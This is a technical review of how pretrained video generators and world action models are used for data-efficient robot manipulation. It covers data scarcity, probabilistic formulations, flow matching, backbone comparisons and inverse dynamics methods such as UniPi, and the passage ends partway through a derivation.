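# Learned world models for robots: can pretrained video models support data-efficient control?

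## What a world model is and why robots are short of data

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a scene will change. Given a picture of a mug on a table, it might generate the next second of video, or only a few numbers for where the mug will be. Some world models also take into account the movement a robot is about to make. Since 2025, many robotics groups have built controllers on top of large video generators, which turn a sentence into a film clip. Internet video shows objects falling, sliding and tipping over, and people picking them up. These groups hope that a generator trained on enough of it has learned a good deal of everyday physics, so that a robot doesn't have to learn everything from its own scarce examples.

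### The shortage

Most robots that learn do so by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control (teleoperation) while a computer records the camera images, the robot's joint positions and every command. Each recording is called a demonstration. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes how a model then learns to predict the operator's next actions from the images and joint positions at a given moment. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the gap between its predictions and what the operator did. Demonstrations fit the robot well because they come from the robot itself, but collecting them requires buying the robot and having a person operate it. Operators often cannot feel what the gripper touches, so delicate handling comes out clumsy, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings end up useful.

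*Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) reports that teleoperation took two people and yielded about 14 minutes of demonstrations per person-hour, while one person filming a task done by hand got about 45 minutes. People also finish a task faster with their own hands, so the gap in completed demonstrations was wider, at 38 versus 214 per person-hour. At 14 minutes per person-hour, collecting a million hours of demonstrations would take more than 2,000 people working full time for a year.

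Nobody has made a million hours of robot demonstrations. A million hours of video of people, on the other hand, already exists as a dataset, and Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanScale*, set it beside the main public collections:

| Dataset | Hours | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| DROID | 350 | 50 people teleoperating robot arms over 12 months |
| Open X-Embodiment | about 2,000–3,000 | 60 robot datasets in one pool, 22 types of robot |
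| AgiBot World | 2,976 | a fleet of 100 robots |
| Ego4D | 3,670 | 931 people wearing cameras in daily life |
| Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | 14,228 workers with head-mounted cameras, mostly in factories |
| HumanNet | 1,000,000 | video gathered from the web |

By one estimate, all public robot data together comes to about 20,000 hours. The largest single open dataset of robots at work, ABC-130K, has 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything*. Companies hold more data privately. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, list about 10,000 hours of training data for π0, a well-known model from the company Physical Intelligence, and about 20,000 for LingBot-VLA.

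Generalist has found a way around the shortage of robot data but has not ended it. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* has a section headed "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data", a claim based on 270,000 hours of manipulation recordings. All of those hours came from people wearing cheap recording devices on the job, not from robots.

Simulation helps make up for the shortage of robot data when the task is walking. Understanding AI reports that basically every maker of humanoid robots now teaches them to walk in a simulator. Handling objects is harder. In 2017, researchers tried to teach a simulated robot to hammer a nail by trial and error, and it never succeeded when it was rewarded only for driving the nail. With hand-designed intermediate rewards, it needed 50 hours of training and ended with an awkward grip, partly because the simulator got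 friction wrong. Using 25 human demonstrations cut the time to about six hours and improved the technique. A more recent project at the Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of simulated handling across 94,200 virtual environments. The resulting model worked on a real robot for jobs like putting an apple on a plate, but the researchers left cloth, food, liquids and tight insertions as open problems. Much of what people want a household robot to do involves these.

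### The proposal

Video has the variety that robot data lacks, but it doesn't include robot commands. For example, a clip of someone lifting a mug contains no joint angles. The proposal is therefore to start with a network pretrained on huge amounts of video as the backbone of the robot model, and to use the small stock of demonstrations mainly to connect that backbone to one robot's motors.

Its advocates claim that robots will need less data of their own and will cope better with conditions absent from their training. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) report that their model, DreamZero, makes more than twice the progress of its rivals on tests of new places and tasks, and adapts to an unfamiliar robot from 30 minutes of data. NVIDIA, whose researchers built DreamZero, nevertheless labels the reasons behind such claims as hypotheses in *Pretrained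 to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*. The first is that working out an action is easier once the desired outcome is in view. The second is that a model that generates video from text has already linked words to physical change, so demonstrations need not teach that link from scratch. The third is that training on a wide range of video keeps a model from memorising a small robot dataset. NVIDIA cites simulation results and a few early signals from real robots as support, but concedes that clean matched comparisons are missing. In *World Model for Robot Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) also call it an open empirical question whether video backbones beat backbones pretrained on images and text.

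### The models and how they fit together

A robot arm with a two-fingered gripper has a mug in front of it and is given the instruction "pick up the mug". Here o is what the robot observes now (its camera images and its own joint positions), l is the instruction, a is the action, and o′ is the observations that follow. In practice a is nearly always an action chunk, a short run of commands that the model predicts together and the robot carries out before or during the next prediction. In DreamZero, for example, a chunk holds 48 commands and lasts 1.6 seconds. Chunks make motion smoother and leave fewer opportunities for small errors to accumulate.

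A policy maps what the robot observes, and usually an instruction, to actions:

π(a | o, l)

This is the probability of each possible action given the observation and the instruction. For the mug, it covers the motions of reaching out, closing the fingers and lifting. It is a probability distribution because more than one action may work. The gripper can take the mug by the handle or by the rim, and averaging the two grasps would make it close on empty space.

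A forward dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current one and an action:

p(o′ | o, a)

If a planned motion brings a robot's fingers in two centimetres too far to the left, the world model's predicted frames should show them knocking over the mug the robot is reaching for. A robot with such a model can compare several motions before making any of them.

An inverse dynamics model works the other way and infers the action that links two observations:

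p(a | o, o′)

An inverse dynamics model can infer the actions "close, then raise" from one frame with a mug on the table and another with the mug held in the air between the fingers. It can miss details that the camera doesn't capture. For example, a firm grip and a weak one can look identical until the mug slips.

Instruction-conditioned video prediction goes from the present view and the words to a film of the task:

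p(o′ | o, l)

The model outputs a clip of the gripper lifting the mug, with no commands attached. Training doesn't require commands either, so this kind of model can learn from action-free video, which is footage of a person or robot doing a task with no record of the actions.

In the broad sense, forward dynamics and instruction-conditioned video prediction are both world models. Hou and colleagues use a narrower definition. They count an instruction as a sort of high-level action, but they require the model's predictions to be useful for controlling a robot, so generating plausible video is not enough. World models also don't have to predict video. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) separates models that predict observations from models that predict a state, which can be a compact vector, a set of tracked points on a mug, or the mug's position and speed.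 A model that predicts a state can ignore irrelevant details such as the wallpaper, but a person or another network must first decide what belongs in the state.

Two families of policy compete to use all this. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, has the same formula as any policy, π(a | o, l). What sets it apart is the starting point, a network pretrained on images and text, which engineers then train further on demonstrations. RT-2, which introduced the term, wrote robot actions as text so that the language model could output them like words. A VLA may recognise a mug it has never met, because the web is full of pictures of mugs, but it still has to learn from robot data how "pick up" translates into movement. A world action model, or WAM, starts from a video model or another predictive model and learns to predict future observations as well as actions:

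p(o′, a | o, l)

Usage of the term is not quite settled. Zhang and colleagues require the two predictions to be coupled, directly or indirectly, while the robot is acting, but researchers also use the term for systems that predict video only during training.

The WAM formula ties the others together. By the ordinary rules of probability it splits into two factors:

p(o′, a | o, l) = p(o′ | o, l) × p(a | o, o′, l)

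The right side has two factors, video prediction and inverse dynamics, and the second takes the instruction as an extra input. Ye and colleagues drop the instruction from the second factor, on the reasonable assumption that it adds nothing once the future frames show the mug rising. Summing the left side over all possible futures gives the plain policy. Hou and colleagues use this to argue that policies, world models and inverse dynamics models can all be derived from one joint distribution.

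The split is also supposed to reduce the need for robot data, because only inverse dynamics, the narrower problem, requires recorded actions. Video prediction handles the harder problem of what should happen to the mug, and needs only video and captions. But the equation holds for any joint distribution, so it does not guarantee that a generator trained on web clips will correctly predict what this gripper will do on this table. Zhang and colleagues point out that errors in the predicted video can pass straight into the actions.

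These ideas are much older than the current models. Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the term "world model" into machine learning in 1990, with recurrent networks that predicted what an agent would observe next and used those predictions to train the agent. In 2016 Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine applied the idea to a real robot arm in a method they called visual foresight. Robots pushed objects around with little supervision, a network learned how the pixels would move under a given command, and a planner picked the commands whose predicted video moved a chosen pixel to its target. David Ha and Schmidhuber revived the term in 2018 with agents that learned to drive a virtual car and play a video game inside learned simulations. The Dreamer agents continued this work, and DayDreamer carried them over to physical robots. Such systems mostly learned their dynamics from scratch, for one setting at a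 time. In 2023 UniPi started instead from a text-conditioned video generator, which produced a video of the task before the robot acted, and an inverse dynamics model inferred the actions from that video. NVIDIA recalls that WAMs were still a small subfield in October 2025. Strong open video generators such as Wan gave the approach a much better backbone, and within months papers on it were appearing almost daily.

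### How diffusion and flow matching generate video and actions

Nearly all of these generators are diffusion models or close relatives. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the original scheme. Training adds random noise to a clean example in many small steps until only noise is left. A network learns to reverse the process, typically by estimating the noise in a corrupted example. To generate something new, the program starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise step by step. A video diffusion model does this with frames. Earlier predictors shifted pixels around or tried to produce the frame in a single pass, and struggled with complex interactions between objects.

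Flow matching, the training method behind most current robot models, simplifies the path. It draws a straight line from a noise sample x₀ to a clean sample x₁, with t running from 0 (noise) to 1 (clean data):

x(t) = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀

The network learns the velocity along that line, which is just v = x₁ − x₀.

Suppose the correct action, on a normalised scale, is to move the gripper by 0.6, and the random draw is −0.4. At t = 0.25 the mixture is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.15. The velocity is 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1.0. In training, the network receives −0.15, the time 0.25, the camera image and the instruction, and should output 1.0. If it outputs 0.8, the penalty is the squared error, 0.04. In use, the correct action is unknown, so the program draws noise, gets a velocity from the network, moves a little way along it and repeats. With a perfect network and four equal steps, the value goes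 from −0.4 to −0.15, 0.10, 0.35 and finally 0.6.

Taking one big step can fail when the demonstrations differ. Suppose half of them move the gripper by 0.6 towards the handle, and half by −0.6 towards the far rim. Pure noise contains no information about which movement is coming, so the network's best prediction at t = 0 is the velocity towards their average. A single full step therefore lands at 0, which is neither grip. With several smaller steps, the value drifts to one side early on, and later predictions keep it moving towards that side. Each step requires a full run of a very large network, which makes it harder for the robot to react quickly.

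Video uses the same arithmetic on far more numbers, so a separate network first compresses the frames. Wan 2.1 shrinks video by a factor of four in time and eight in both height and width, and its generator works entirely on the compressed version, called the latent. Much of the diffusion literature, including Mei and colleagues, reverses the time convention used above and writes x₀ for the clean data.

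### Three meanings of "data-efficient"

"Data-efficient" can mean that a robot needs fewer demonstrations for each new task, such as 20 recordings of hanging up a mug instead of 200. It can mean that the robot needs fewer hours of robot data in total, including the data used in pretraining. It can also mean that the robot needs fewer action labels, even if it trains on many hours of video without them. A system can be data-efficient in one of these senses but not in another.

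Generalist, for example, reports that its *GEN-1* model, from April 2026, averages 99% success on tasks where its previous model managed 64% and a version without pretraining 19%, with about an hour of robot data for each result. Pretraining used no robot data, so *GEN-1* needs few demonstrations per task and few robot hours in total. However, it was pretrained on half a million hours of recordings from people wearing devices. Generalist had measured the earlier dataset in action trajectories, so action labels were hardly scarce. A university group cannot reproduce the one-hour result without a corpus of that size.

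To show that pretraining helped, an experiment must compare results with and without the pretrained model at the same number of demonstrations. Learning from few demonstrations is not enough evidence, because ACT, the method that introduced action chunks, learned precise two-armed skills from 50 demonstrations without a video backbone.

Dataset sizes are hard to compare because, according to Kadam and Parsa, a large share of papers report training data in incompatible units or not at all. An hour of the short teleoperated episodes in the person-hour comparison above, at roughly 22 seconds each, holds about 160 demonstrations, while an hour of the recordings behind DreamZero, which average 4.4 minutes, holds about 14. The line between labelled and unlabelled data is also blurred. Ma and colleagues estimate hand positions in ordinary first-person video and use them as stand-ins for robot actions,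 which gives them a kind of action label without a robot.

### Four kinds of novelty

Researchers call a test in distribution when its conditions resemble the training data and out of distribution otherwise. This distinction is too coarse for judging a robot, because test conditions can differ from the training data in largely unrelated ways.

The mildest change is in appearance and layout, for example when the same mug is on the same table but under a different lamp or slightly to the left. Next come new places and objects, such as a kitchen the robot has never been in or a mug with an odd handle. A new task or motion requires something the demonstrations never contained, like unscrewing a lid when all the training was picking and placing. With a new robot body, or "embodiment", the same commands no longer produce the same movements. Progress on one kind of change does not imply progress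 on another. When Physical Intelligence removed parts of the training data for its model π0.5, it found that data from other robots and other environments mattered for unseen homes, while web data mainly helped with unfamiliar objects.

Papers differ in which tests they call "seen" and "unseen". Ye and colleagues define a task as a motion together with a type of object, so folding a black shirt after training on a red one is a "seen" task, while folding socks is "unseen". All their tests also take place in new locations with new objects. In Ma and colleagues' study, even the "seen" tests include object instances absent from training. Two results labeled "unseen" may therefore measure quite different things.

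A success rate is the fraction of attempts in which the robot finishes the task. Many papers prefer task progress, which is the fraction of a task's stages that the robot completed. A robot that reaches the mug, grips it and then drops it on the way up gets most of the credit for progress but none for success.

Several datasets and benchmarks recur in the experiments. DROID is a set of more than 50,000 real demonstrations with Franka robot arms, spread over 564 scenes. Laboratories that own the same arm often train on it and then run their own tests. RoboTwin 2.0 is a simulator for two-armed tasks that generates training data and randomly varies the scene. LIBERO is a simulated benchmark for how well manipulation skills transfer between tasks, and it has become easy. Kadam and Parsa report that a better fine-tuning recipe raised one VLA's score on it from 76.5% to 97.1%. They also review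 evidence that some models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. LIBERO-Plus tests for this weakness by rerunning LIBERO's tasks with altered camera angles, lighting, backgrounds, object positions and instruction wording.

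## What pretraining on video gives a robot model

A world action model begins as a video generator with three parts: an autoencoder that compresses frames, a large transformer that makes the predictions, and a text encoder that turns the instruction into numbers. Engineers usually keep the autoencoder and text encoder unchanged and retrain the transformer on robot data. Any benefit from internet video therefore comes mostly from the transformer's starting weights.

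### Frames in, velocities out

The autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses video into a latent, and a decoder, which rebuilds the clip from it. Wan's autoencoder encodes the first frame alone and later frames in groups of four, so T frames become 1 + (T − 1)/4 latent frames and the robot's current view has its own latent frame. Seventeen frames of 416 by 240 pixels become five latent frames of 52 by 30 positions. Grouping those positions into two-by-two blocks gives 390 tokens per latent frame, or 1,950 for the clip. A token is a vector that the transformer processes as one unit, and in every layer, attention combines information from other tokens into each one.

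A text encoder processes the instruction, and every layer of the transformer uses its output. *OpenWAM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds the robot's own state, such as the position and rotation of its gripper, as one more token beside the text. The generator takes a single picture, so views from several cameras are usually tiled into one frame. For each noisy video token, the transformer then outputs a velocity, as in the worked example for the gripper, and after a few steps the latent is clean. The decoder could turn the latent back into frames, but *OpenWAM* skips that step during control because the robot doesn't need the pictures. The actions come either from extra tokens in the same transformer or from a smaller second transformer, the action expert, which takes the video transformer's internal features as input.

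Robot world models often build on one of a few pretrained video backbones. Wan2.1-I2V-14B, which DreamZero uses, has 14 billion parameters and turns an image and a caption into video. Wan2.2-TI2V-5B has 5 billion and is popular when computing power is limited. The main alternative is NVIDIA's Cosmos family. Cosmos 3 comes in sizes of 4, 16 and 64 billion parameters, and according to NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs*, its training data included 767 million images, 348 million videos and 8 million samples of action data. A policy built on Cosmos 3 therefore starts from a backbone that has already trained on action data from robot arms and cars, as well as on video.

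### Whether the video prior does the work

Ye and colleagues compared DreamZero with backbones of 14 billion and 5 billion parameters, both trained on the same 500 hours of varied robot recordings. The larger version reached 50% task progress (standard error 6.3 points) and the smaller one 21% (4.2 points). The smaller model more often generated video of impossible events, and its actions were wrong in those cases too. VLAs of matching size scored 0%. The researchers built these by taking vision-language models of 8 and 32 billion parameters, keeping the first half of the layers and attaching an action module. Robots running these VLAs often hovered near an object without touching it.

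The gap is large, but the test covered only three easy tasks (moving fruit, taking fruit out of a bag and wiping up a mess) and used half the training steps of the main experiments. The matched VLAs had never trained on robot data before, whereas VLAs with thousands of hours of earlier robot training made progress in the paper's main tests. The 0% result therefore shows that a vision-language model learned nothing usable from these 500 hours alone, which is too little to conclude that video backbones beat VLAs in general.

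Wang and colleagues found a much smaller effect of backbone size. They built the same policy on four video backbones of 1.3, 2, 5 and 14 billion parameters and tested it in the RoboTwin 2.0 simulator. Success rose with size, but the largest model beat the 5-billion model by only 1.40 percentage points. They trained the policies on 27,500 demonstrations that covered the test conditions, whereas DreamZero's tests used rooms and objects absent from its training. The results probably differ because a stronger prior helps more in conditions the robot data doesn't cover, though no experiment has varied backbone size and data coverage together. The four backbones also differ in architecture and training data, so Wang and colleagues don't attribute the gains to parameter count alone.

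A cleaner test keeps the architecture but discards the pretrained weights. *SCAR* (2026) tested a forward dynamics model built on Wan this way, and the version trained from scratch did worse on a new robot when data was scarce. *ViVa* (2026) ran the same test on a network that scores how well a robot is doing partway through a task, and performance fell on box packing, shirt folding and tidying paper rolls. Both networks are components of a robot-learning system rather than policies that move the arm.

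Chun, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *How Representational Priors Shape Generalization in World Action Models*, asked what makes one backbone a better start than another for a whole policy. They took 40 ordinary scenes from the LIBERO simulator and 1,200 altered versions with different lighting, background, camera angle or image noise. The correct action was the same in every version. Let h(x) be the features that a layer of the backbone computes for scene x, before any robot training. The 40 clean scenes span a set of directions along which the backbone tells scenes apart, and the matrix P projects onto those directions. An alteration T shifts the features by d = h(Tx) − h(x), and the score is the share of that shift lying outside them:

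q = 1 − ‖Pd‖² / ‖d‖²

If the shift has length 5 and its component within the clean directions has length 3, then q = 1 − 9/25 = 0.64. When q is near 1, a new lamp moves the features in a direction that doesn't help distinguish one scene from another, so a policy can easily learn to ignore the change. When q is near 0, the new lamp changes the features much as rearranging the table would. The researchers averaged q over layers and scenes, called the result nuisance orthogonality, and compared it with the success of WAMs trained on ordinary LIBERO and tested on the altered scenes of LIBERO-Plus.

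| Backbone | Type | Nuisance orthogonality | Success on altered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | image editor | 0.799 | 89.0% |
| OmniGen2 | image generator and editor | 0.746 | 77.3% |
| Kiwi-Edit | video editor, adapted from Wan2.2-5B | 0.786 | 77.1% |
| MAGI-1 | video generator | 0.750 | 76.2% |
| SANA-Video 2.0 | video generator | 0.742 | 75.4% |
| Ovis-U1 | image model | 0.772 | 72.9% |
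| FlashMotion | video generator, adapted from Wan2.2-5B | 0.645 | 64.0% |
| FLUX.2, random weights | untrained | 0.724 | 63.9% |
| Wan2.2-5B | video generator | 0.594 | 46.5% |

Pretraining mattered, since FLUX.2 lost 25 points when it started from random weights. But even then it beat the pretrained Wan2.2, so some of its advantage lies in the architecture and the autoencoder. The most informative comparison is between Wan2.2 and Kiwi-Edit, which have the same underlying network and similar action experts. Kiwi-Edit, which was trained further on video editing, scored about 30 points higher. Chun and colleagues suggest that editing teaches a model to change the lighting or the wall while keeping everything else in place, whereas video generation mostly teaches continuity and motion.

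Robot training then widened the difference. In FLUX.2, it increased the distinctions between real scenes 13.4-fold but the effect of visual alterations less than threefold. In Wan2.2, the distinctions grew 4.4-fold and the effect of the alterations grew between 3.2- and 5.6-fold, so visual alterations still easily disrupted the policy. When the camera moved, Wan2.2 scored 16.4% and FLUX.2 scored 77.6%.

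The correlation between the two columns of figures works out at about 0.91, but it falls to about 0.76 without the best and worst backbones, and the sample is only nine models. Chun and colleagues call their evidence observational and limit it to simulated changes of appearance. The tests support the claim that visual pretraining helps a model ignore irrelevant detail. Because none of them required a new movement, they do not test whether pretraining also gives the model a grasp of physics, the benefit its advocates stress most.

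### Further pretraining on robot video

Web video rarely shows robot arms, and generators such as Wan produce all the frames of a clip together, so later frames influence earlier ones. A robot has no access to future frames. *OpenWAM* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addressed both problems before adding any actions. It continued training Wan2.2-5B on over 10,000 hours of video without action labels, and made the model causal by restricting its attention so that each stretch of video depends only on the present and the past. This Stanford project is unrelated to the work of the same name by Wang and colleagues.

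Most of that video shows robots, and about half is synthetic. On the project page, Yu and colleagues list 14,640 hours of source footage, of which 7,434 come from a simulated dataset and only 221 from a collection of people using their hands. Training took 14 days on 32 NVIDIA B200 chips. This approach reduces the need for action labels but not for robot hours.

On LIBERO-Long, the LIBERO suite of multi-stage tasks, a policy that predicts video and then actions succeeded 68.4% of the time when it started from the original Wan weights and 97.8% when it started from the adapted ones. Yu and colleagues kept the architecture and downstream training fixed, but they did not separate the effects of robot video and causal adaptation, so they attribute the 29.4-point gain to both together. Fast-WAM, a rival policy built on the same Wan2.2-5B, scores 95.2% on the suite without extra robot pretraining.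 The 68.4% may therefore partly reflect performance that the generator lost when it was made causal with few demonstrations, and regained through training on 10,000 hours of video.

Wang and colleagues tested further pretraining under a fixed budget of 600 hours. They compared no extra pretraining, robot data only, and two mixtures, each with 350 hours of first-person human video and 250 hours of robot data. They then fine-tuned every model identically on tidy simulated scenes. The extra pretraining helped modestly on tidy scenes and strongly on cluttered, randomised ones. Robot data alone worked best on tidy scenes, while the mixtures worked best on randomised ones. As in the backbone-size results, the extra data helped mainly in conditions the demonstrations did not cover.

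NVIDIA reports a similar gain for Cosmos 3. A policy that started from a checkpoint trained on several kinds of action data scored 36.8% on the RoboLab benchmark, while one trained with the same recipe, data and compute from the base checkpoint scored 28.1%. NVIDIA takes this as evidence for the architecture, but the two policies differed only in the earlier training of their checkpoints.

The wording of captions can matter as much as the footage. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which starts from Wan2.1-14B, attributes the failures of existing WAMs to two causes, one of which is that video generators learn to make attractive clips rather than to follow instructions about handling objects. The paper tested several models on 50 photographs with instructions for a human hand and 50 with instructions for a robot, and a GPT-based judge decided whether each generated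 clip followed the instruction. With only its web pretraining, Wan2.1-14B succeeded on 32% of the human cases and 4% of the robot cases.

VPP2 uses event-level pretraining, in which recordings are cut into clips of 1 to 12 seconds that each cover one complete step of a task. A vision-language model wrote a detailed caption for each clip, naming the hand or gripper, the target object and the manner of the movement. The generator learned to predict frames spread over the whole event. If clips instead last a fixed two seconds, the caption "put the mug in the sink" may be paired with a clip that shows only an arm reaching out, which weakens the link between words and outcome. VPP2 followed 80% of the human instructions and 90% of the robot ones, compared with 48% and 42% for a version that predicted fixed-length clips, and 70% and 78% for the 64-billion-parameter Cosmos 3.

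A second training stage converts the generator to make fixed eight-second predictions for robots and compresses its many denoising steps into a single step that takes about 0.12 seconds. The researchers add an action expert of 0.9 billion parameters only in the third stage.

On ALOHA, a two-armed research robot, VPP2 succeeded 58.5% of the time across ten categories of task, against 40.0% for the VLA π0.5 and 20.5% for a 14-billion-parameter version of Fast-WAM. VPP2 had no task-specific training, though its training data did include the ALOHA robot. The other two had trained on the same ALOHA recordings, but not on the rest of VPP2's video. VPP2 also uses a vision-language model to rewrite requests as explicit steps, so its lead can't be attributed to event-level pretraining alone. In simulation, the policies trained on the same LIBERO demonstrations and were then tested on LIBERO-OOD, which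 recombines familiar objects, layouts and goals into new tasks. Fast-WAM fell from 97.6% on ordinary LIBERO to 9.4%, and Cosmos Policy, which also builds on a video model, fell from 98.5% to 10.5%. π0.5 scored 26.8% on LIBERO-OOD and VPP2 scored 63.9%, so the two video-based policies without event-level pretraining did worse than the VLA at recombining what they had learned.

The second problem, according to Guo and colleagues, is that naively adding action components to a video model can badly damage its ability to generalise, a claim they base mainly on earlier work by Mishra and colleagues. They therefore freeze the video model's weights early in action training and let it adapt only through small add-on matrices (LoRA). *Most of the Way There* (2026) takes the same precaution with a world model that predicts the effects of given actions. It freezes the whole video prior and trains only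 0.34% new parameters, on the grounds that adaptation can erode what the prior has learned.

Other groups got worse results when they limited updates to the backbone. Ye and colleagues tried LoRA on DreamZero, got worse results and went back to updating every transformer layer. In *Learning Transferable Dynamics Priors from Action to World Modeling* (2026), training everything together gave better video and better actions than freezing the parts that predict video. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) offers a possible reason. Training a video model on footage from the target setting cut its prediction error 33.9-fold, but the corrections that action training then sent into the model kept 96.0% of their size. The model still had nearly as much to learn about control as before, even though it had almost nothing left to learn about prediction. Smaller updates may work for Guo and colleagues because the backbone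 they protect already follows robot instructions.

### Appearance against dynamics

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control*: video generators learn the wrong thing because their autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct pixels. Its latents preserve the grain of a wooden table as faithfully as the position of the mug, but carry little information about what things are or how they move. The researchers also say that converting a finished generator to causal form relies on scarce robot data and may erase part of what it learned from the web.

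Their alternative, LingBot-VA 2.0, trains the whole stack for robots from the start, on web images and video. Its autoencoder must still rebuild the frames, but it must also match the features of a frozen vision network that has learned what objects are. A second network then looks at two successive latents, z(t) and z(t+1), and summarises the change between them in a short vector ℓ, a latent action. A third must predict the next latent from the current one and ℓ alone:

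ẑ(t+1) = K·z(t) + δ

Both K and δ come from ℓ. K moves information from place to place in the image, as when a mug slides to the left, and δ adds what movement cannot explain, such as the patch of table that the mug had hidden. Because ℓ is far smaller than the latent, it cannot copy the next frame and has to describe the change. This makes ℓ a rough substitute for action labels in unlabelled web video. The transformer trains on these latents in causal form from the start, so it does not have to be converted later.

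Zhang, Li and colleagues report that the model adapts to tasks from 10 to 15 demonstrations and clearly outperforms both π0.5 and its own predecessor. The new version changes the autoencoder, the causal training and the transformer's internal design together, so comparing it with the predecessor can't isolate the effect of any one change. The predecessor was converted from a ready-made video generator and scores 98.5% on LIBERO-Long, so conversion can still produce a strong model.

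*Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* (2026) pretrains the action expert on unlabelled video. With 25 demonstrations per task on RoboTwin 2.0, this gave a 72.0% success rate, compared with 65.0% for pretraining with latent actions and 60.6% for pretraining only the visual features.

*What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison of what a robot model should predict. It starts from a VLA built on a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model and adds future prediction in four ways, from a light extra training objective to a separate predictor network. In each design, the model predicts how a frozen encoder would represent future frames. The paper tests six encoders: DINOv3 and SigLIP, which produce semantic features that group images by what they contain; two autoencoders that rebuild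 pixels, one of them Wan's; VGGT, which specialises in 3D geometry; and V-JEPA 2.1, which specialises in video dynamics.

DINOv3 and SigLIP improved average success in all four designs, both on ordinary LIBERO and on the altered scenes of LIBERO-Plus. Wan's autoencoder helped under familiar conditions but lagged when the scenes changed, although the other pixel autoencoder still gave modest gains. On altered scenes, the dynamics encoder gave the largest gain in one design but did worse than the plain VLA in another, so a target that encodes motion does not reliably help. With DINOv3 as the target, the best design raised success on LIBERO-Plus from 71.8% to 76.2%. On four real-robot tasks, the four designs raised success from 45.0% to between 56.3% and 73.8%.

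These experiments favour semantic targets for a VLA that learns to predict from scratch, but replacing the latents of a pretrained video generator is a different problem. Wang and colleagues came closer to testing it by keeping the architecture of Wan2.2-5B, giving it random weights and training it with each of four encoders. DINOv3's features did worse than FLUX.2's pixel autoencoder when used directly, with 768 numbers per position. When compressed to 48 numbers, they did clearly better than FLUX.2's autoencoder and nearly matched Wan's own, which did best. Wang and colleagues conclude that having compact, information-rich latents matters more than whether the encoder is semantic or pixel-based.

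Starting from random weights made the comparison fair, but it also removed the main reason to use Wan. Wan's transformer was pretrained on latents from its own autoencoder, so a team that switches to semantic latents must either give up most of the pretraining or, like Zhang, Li and colleagues, pretrain again. None of the published comparisons covered here tests a pretrained generator with pixel latents against an equally well-trained one with semantic latents on the same robot data.

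## Recovering robot movements from predicted video

A video generator produces pictures, but a robot needs commands. The simplest way to connect the two is to keep the video model as a video model and add a translator. The video model generates a clip of the robot doing the task, and an inverse dynamics model then infers the action between each frame and the next:

ô₁, …, ô_H ~ p(o′ | o, l)

âₜ = D(ôₜ, ôₜ₊₁)

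The hats mark predictions, H is the number of predicted frames, ô₀ is the robot's real current view, and D is the inverse dynamics model. These are the two factors of the WAM formula, each with its own network.

### UniPi

Imitation learning used inverse dynamics models before anyone paired them with video generators. In *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (2018), an agent first learned the inverse dynamics of its own body by trying out actions, then used that model to infer the missing actions in demonstrations that contained only observations. *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniPi, which uses such a model to recover actions from the output of a text-conditioned video generator.

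The generator takes the current camera image and the instruction. Ordinary text-to-video models let the scene change from frame to frame, which ruins a plan, so the researchers trained theirs with the first frame as an input and supplied that frame again alongside every frame it denoised. The generator makes a sparse set of frames first and then fills in the ones between. On a simulated block-placing task, success was 13.2% without the first frame as an input, 52.4% with it, and 59.1% when the researchers also repeated that frame during denoising and generated the sparse frames first. The inverse dynamics model is small and trained separately from the generator, so it can use a separate, smaller dataset of mediocre simulated behaviour.

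In the main test, a simulated arm followed instructions such as "put a red block right of a cyan block". The generator trained on 200,000 example videos, and 30% of the instructions appeared only at test time. On those, UniPi succeeded 60.1% of the time when placing blocks and 46.1% when arranging them relative to each other. The best of four policies that predicted actions directly succeeded 13.2% and 9.6% of the time. On three tasks absent from its training, UniPi succeeded 45.7% to 75.5% of the time, compared with 10.5% to 21.7% for the best competing method on each task.

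For real robot scenes, Du and colleagues assessed only the generated videos, using a classifier on the last frame of each clip to determine whether the task was complete. The classifier passed 72.6% of clips from a generator trained only on robot footage, and 77.1% when the generator had first been trained on 14 million captioned internet videos. Generating a highly realistic video could take a minute, and in every experiment the simulated robot carried out the whole plan without new observations, so a robot working this way would keep lifting after a mug had slipped from its grip.

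### Why the split can save robot data

Only the inverse dynamics model needs recorded actions, and they don't have to come from demonstrations of the task. A robot moving its arm at random also produces pairs of frames with a known action between them, and this "self-play" requires no skilled operator.

Inverse dynamics also seems easier to learn than a policy. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models* (2026) argues that this is because the true inverse mapping tends to be a simpler function than the expert's policy and is often less random. For example, an expert looking at the mug may reach for the handle or the rim, but once the next frame shows the gripper moving towards the handle, only one of those actions fits.

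Schäfer, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *When does predictive inverse dynamics outperform behavior cloning?*, put a number on this advantage. They compared direct imitation, which predicts the action from the present alone, with a method that predicts a future state and infers the action from both. If the future is known exactly, the expected squared error falls by

Δ = E[ Var( E[a | o, o′] ) ]

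The inner term is the best guess at the action given the present o and the future o′. The variance measures how much that guess changes across the possible futures, and the outer average is over present situations. In the earlier example, half the demonstrations move the gripper by 0.6 and half by −0.6. Without the future, the best guess is 0, with a squared error of 0.36. Knowing the future reduces the error to zero, so Δ = 0.36.

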